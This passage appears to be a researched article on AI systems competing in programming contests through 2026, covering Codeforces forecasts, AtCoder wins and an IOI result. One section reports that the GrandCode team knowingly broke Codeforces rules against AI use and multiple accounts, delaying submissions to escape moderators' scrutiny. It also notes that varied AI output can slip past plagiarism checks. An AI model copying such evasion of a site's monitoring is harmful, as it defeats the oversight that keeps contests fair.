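But this result was not the same as beating the best individual on Codeforces. The human contestants were students in teams of three who shared one computer, so only one teammate at a time could type and test code, while OpenAI's two models could work on all the problems at once. The contest also excluded top competitors who were no longer students or had used up their chances to take part.

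The problems were also easier on average than those that separate the leaders on Codeforces. Four of the 12 were each solved by at least 135 of the 139 teams, so they are almost no help in ranking the very best competitors. OpenAI's system might have solved much harder problems or failed on the next one, so its perfect score can't be used to place it above or below a rating of 3985.

### Sakana AI wins an open contest

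On 14 December, 17 days before the Codeforces questions closed, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. It beat all 804 human participants in the four-hour online contest. The company describes this as the first known win by an AI agent in a major live optimisation contest.

Contestants had to solve an investment problem, deciding over 500 steps when to buy machines that produced apples, machines that built those machines, and so on. ALE-Agent took first place with its first submission, two hours into the contest. It then traded the lead with yosupo, one of the July finalists, before going ahead for good at about two and a half hours.

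ALE-Agent's program first built a plan by repeatedly choosing the option that looked best at the time. It then improved the plan with simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Many of its changes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, which made it easier to switch to a different investment strategy.

Iwata had found human creativity decisive in July, but was impressed that ALE-Agent's solution went beyond what this problem's writers had expected. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had thought it would be difficult for language models because it seemed to require insight from experiments. That insight did not appear in the logs, and Nochide still considered humans better at this kind of thinking. He thought the agent had won by combining a language model's reasoning with an overwhelming amount of trial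 and error.

That trial and error took 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and cost about $1,300 in total. This was about 16 times what Patrik's Manifold question allowed for a Codeforces contest, though a company or even a keen individual could easily afford it. The win is also hard to credit to any single model, because Sakana AI built the winning agent specially for optimisation contests and had it use both models.

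ALE-Agent's results over many contests were much less impressive than this win. Sakana AI calculated the agent's overall AtCoder heuristic rating as 2592, which would have placed it 66th among active users. The 12 finalists whom AtCoder profiled in 2026 were all rated 2904 or higher, and yosupo, whom ALE-Agent had just beaten, was rated 3224.

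## How the questions came out, and when an AI beat the best humans

The Codeforces questions closed on 31 December 2025, and traders who bet on AI very probably lost. Copies of McAleese's and Bayesian's question pages date from before the deadline, so they do not show how or when the questions resolved, or whether anyone disputed the result. The outcomes below are inferences from the questions' terms and the ratings published by the deadline.

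### What the terms imply

McAleese's question could resolve yes only if a lab announced a rating above 3985. The highest AI rating published by the deadline appears to have been o3's 2727, which was a year old by then, so the answer should have been no.

The next big increase came six weeks too late, on 12 February 2026, when Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think. Its Codeforces rating was 3455, according to a post on the site by dhuamanilu (2026), which was still 530 points short of 3985. In April, *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) described Deep Think's result as the best by any earlier AI system, so an overlooked rating above 3985 in 2025 is unlikely.

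Bayesian's question is harder to call. The prices on Manifold on 12 April 2025 were:

| Band | Price | Ratings that fall in it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2750 | 1% | o3, 2727 |
| 2750 to 3000 | 1.2% | – |
| 3000 to 3250 | 3% | – |
| 3250 to 3500 | 7% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 3455 (February 2026) |
| 3500 to 3750 | 8% | – |
| 3750 to 4000 | 8% | – |
| 4000 and over | 72% | – |

If o3's rating was still the best, the lowest band won, and a share bought in April returned about 100 times its price. But Bayesian accepted any reliable report, even about an unreleased model, and some reports gave ranks instead of ratings. In February, Altman had said an internal model ranked around 50th. In September, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that at least a few dozen people were still ahead of models like GPT-5 on Codeforces. A resolver who converted such a rank into a rating would have chosen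 a higher band. But tenth place on the January 2025 leaderboard had a rating of 3379, so neither rank implies a rating close to 4000.

Patrik's answer for 2025 should have resolved to 0% unless someone found a qualifying automated agent on Codeforces, and none is known. The question about an AI being "#1 competitive coder" should have resolved no, consistent with its last price of 4%.

Evidence from other contests also favoured a "no" answer. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human contestants at informatics olympiads and found that GPT-5 was still behind the best humans.

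### The top human rating at the deadline

Benq was probably the top-rated human on 31 December, with a rating at or near 3792. Two copies of the leaderboard from 2026 list Benq at 3792, one of them beside the forum post *Alt accounts found in latest round*. Several lower ratings differ between the two copies, so Benq presumably sat out the rounds in between.

The rating needed for first place was therefore now 193 points below McAleese's threshold. Under the rating formula, an entrant rated 3985 would have beaten Benq in about 75% of contests.

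### Why no AI had a live rating

Before Altman made the forecast, Codeforces had barred AI from reaching first place by competing in its rated rounds. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024), in a version dated 14 September 2024, covers everyone in a rated round, including people who enter out of competition. Under the rule, as MikeMirzayanov set it out, contestants may not give an AI system all or part of a problem to get a solution, or ask it to fix a program that the judge has rejected. They may use it to translate the problem statement and for minor code completion.

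The rule doesn't cover practice outside contests, so a lab could still run a model on past rounds and publish a simulated rating. It could not enter a model in a rated round without an exception from the site. The suggestion in Qingyu's thread that OpenAI's accounts take part unrated would also have needed an exception. AtCoder was more accommodating and gave Sakana AI special permission to enter its agent in live heuristic contests.

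This made Patrik's question, written before the rule existed, nearly impossible to satisfy. From September 2024, the kind of automated agent the question required would have broken the rules of any rated round it entered.

Codeforces tries to enforce its rules by looking for contestants whose programs match each other and do not appear anywhere public, but a commenter immediately pointed out that an AI can write a different program each time. MikeMirzayanov conceded that in online contests "we cannot enforce all the rules strictly". Some accounts may therefore have gained their ratings through AI in 2025, but no lab openly held such an account.

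### How wording decided the IOI question

Manifold's question on whether an AI would win IOI gold before 2026 resolved yes on 18 April 2025, more than three months before OpenAI placed sixth in live competition. The evidence was o3's retrospective score on the 2024 problems, which a trader had pointed out in the comments. The resolution therefore depended heavily on the question's terms.

The question's rules required that the contest be the most recent IOI and that the AI not have seen the problems beforehand. OpenAI's test met both requirements. The 2024 IOI was still the most recent, because the next did not take place until the summer, and o3's training data ended before the 2024 contest.

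It looks weaker under the rules on contest conditions. The AI could have no more time than a human and had to work under substantially equivalent conditions. o3 kept to the official limit on submissions, as Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. But OpenAI ran the test itself, months after the contest, with no official clock. A strict resolver could reasonably have waited for a result from a live contest.

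Another clause made that argument irrelevant. The Manifold question would resolve yes if a matching Metaculus question resolved to a date before the deadline, and a trader reported that it had. The early ruling did little harm, since OpenAI's live result that summer would have led to the same answer. The ruling suggests that a simulated rating above 3985 would have been enough for the Codeforces questions if a lab had published one.

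### Gemini 3 Deep Think: eighth, but not live

Deep Think's rating of 3455 would have ranked eighth on one of the 2026 leaderboards, between Radewoosh at 3461 and tourist at 3428. This is presumably where Li and colleagues got the eighth place they mention. They add that Google obtained the result on past problems, not in a live contest. Under the rating formula, an entrant rated 3455 would finish above Benq in about one of every eight contests.

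According to dhuamanilu, Deep Think had no tools, so it could not run its own code. It might have scored higher with them, since *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributed about 400 points of o4-mini's reported rating to tools.

The best published rating had risen by 728 points in just under 14 months, or about 53 points a month. To reach 3985 by the end of 2025, it would have needed to rise about twice as fast. The two ratings come from different companies using different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the shortfall is too large for that alone to explain.

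### GrandCode's three first places

In March 2026, GrandCode, a system from a team called DeepReinforce, placed first in three live Codeforces rounds. For each round, Li and colleagues give both the score of an account that submitted all the solutions and the score GrandCode would have received by submitting each solution as soon as it was ready.

| Round | Date | Division | Score of the account | Score without delays | Time to finish |
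|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 21 March | 2 | 8,334 | 9,269 | 51 minutes |
| 1088 | 28 March | 1 and 2 | 15,008 | 16,511 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 1089 | 29 March | 2 | 9,506 | 11,596 | 57 minutes |

GrandCode uses the open model Qwen 3.5 as its base and divides the work among several parts. One proposes a conjecture about the problem, such as a formula for the answer, and checks it on small cases against a slow program that tries every possibility. If the conjecture fails, the model gets the counterexample and tries again. This addresses the weakness medallists had found in 2025, when models did poorly on problems that depend on noticing something new.

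Another part writes test cases meant to break the system's own solutions. It keeps any input on which two candidate programs give different answers, because at least one is probably wrong. On 50 real Codeforces problems, the number of solutions that passed the site's hidden tests rose from 42 to 48 with these extra tests, and to 50 once the system could also learn from rejected submissions.

For hard problems GrandCode continues its reinforcement learning during the contest. The usual method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts and compares each attempt's reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

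A = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, which was one of the arguments in 2025 for answering no. GrandCode works in stages and trains on each stage's reward, r_t, as soon as it is available, so the model can start learning before the whole attempt is finished. When the final reward, r_N, arrives, GrandCode applies a correction based on r_N − r_t.

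Only Round 1088 tested GrandCode against the full field, because the other two were Division 2 rounds, which are for lower-rated contestants. Winning one open round is remarkable, but the strongest humans also do it, so it is weak evidence that GrandCode would have stayed at the top of the ratings.

GrandCode also broke the site's rules by taking part. Its developers used a different account for each round (averyjones1, yokeko and Vortex1). They acknowledged that Codeforces has policies against AI-generated content and watches high-ranking accounts closely, and they held back the full set of solutions until the human contestants had nearly finished. The account lost 1,503 points in Round 1088 because of the delay but still came first.

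Using several accounts broke a second rule, that each person may have only one. MikeMirzayanov had earlier reminded users of this rule when he cancelled one contestant's results in a round, banned the account and removed it from the ratings. Codeforces does not appear to have responded publicly to GrandCode, but it would have had grounds to do the same.

The three first places did not produce a rating that could settle any of the questions. Even if Codeforces counted the rounds, a new account cannot get near 3792 with one win. But the problems were new and the site's judge accepted the programs, so the breach of the rules affects the fairness of the contest more than the evidence of what the system could do.

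### OpenAI wins both AtCoder finals

AI's clearest win over the best individual programmers came in July 2026, at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. This time OpenAI entered both divisions, with the organisers' agreement. AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to any human who finished first and beat the AI, but nobody won it.

The heuristic final, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), came first and lasted two days. It had one problem and accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, so the AI could not collect more scores overnight. According to Understanding AI, the organisers had also chosen a problem meant to suit humans. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's system the year before, said the AI "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. Sakana AI had found that fast revision helped most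 in short contests, so speed alone does not easily explain such a margin over two days.

The algorithm final the next day was closer to what Codeforces measures. AtCoder gave 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. OpenAI's system solved all five for the full 8,300 points. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300, the total for A, B and D. None of the 12 human finalists solved C or E.

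The Decoder reports that the AI solved problems A, B and C in under an hour, but took about three hours on D and even longer on E. No human solved C, so the problems that were hard for the humans were not always hard for the AI. Psyho had described AtCoder's on-site algorithm problems as heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, so typing fast without much insight would not have been enough to do well.

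Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the livestream. It was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small amount of added software that let it use more computing power on each problem. It had no internet access. Minaiev had expected it to solve every problem, but said D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen.

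Minaiev also said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems. That would have been January 2026, just after the Codeforces questions closed, so OpenAI apparently had no model good enough to win this final at the deadline. His remark is good evidence that "no" was right in substance and did not depend on a missing announcement or an awkward definition.

### Nvidia's score at the 2026 IOI

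The IOI followed in August, with 375 participants from 92 countries and territories competing in Tashkent (Zhong, 2026, *IOI 2026*). Researchers at Nvidia ran their system on the problems during the contest, and it scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues describe this as the first time an AI had outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set.

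The system had the same time limit, ban on internet access and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the contestants. It was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. Because the system used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 chips, the researchers call the result a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

The model was a version of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, trained further on programming solutions written by another AI model, GLM-5.2. It worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 programs per problem, grouped similar programs together and submitted ten that differed as much as possible. The judge returned a score for each part of the problem. The next round started from the best scores so far and three earlier programs, chosen to keep what already worked and to fill the gaps. In the last round, the model wrote up to 1,000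 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

These repeated attempts raised the average score of a standard version of the system on the 2025 problems from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five. For the live contest, the researchers compressed the model to make it faster. This let it write programs 3.7 times as fast, but cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

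The AI beat the best human, but not by an overwhelming margin. Ficek and colleagues later ran the standard version five times on the 2026 problems, and it averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest score would have put it just behind the top contestant. Because the IOI is for school pupils, the AtCoder algorithm final remains better evidence of how AI compares with the world's best programmers.

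### Contest rules after the AI wins

AtCoder tightened its rules within weeks of the finals. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bars conversational AI from AtCoder's short heuristic contests, whether for understanding the problem, writing code or debugging. The new rules, dated 18 August, still allow certain code-completion features, which AtCoder's regular algorithm contests do not. For long heuristic contests, *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) raised the possibility of two divisions, one for humans only and one for people working with AI.

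Codeforces has no separate ranking for AI systems, and its 2026 leaderboards still had Benq in first place. An AI cannot legitimately take first place, however well it performs, unless the site changes its rules.
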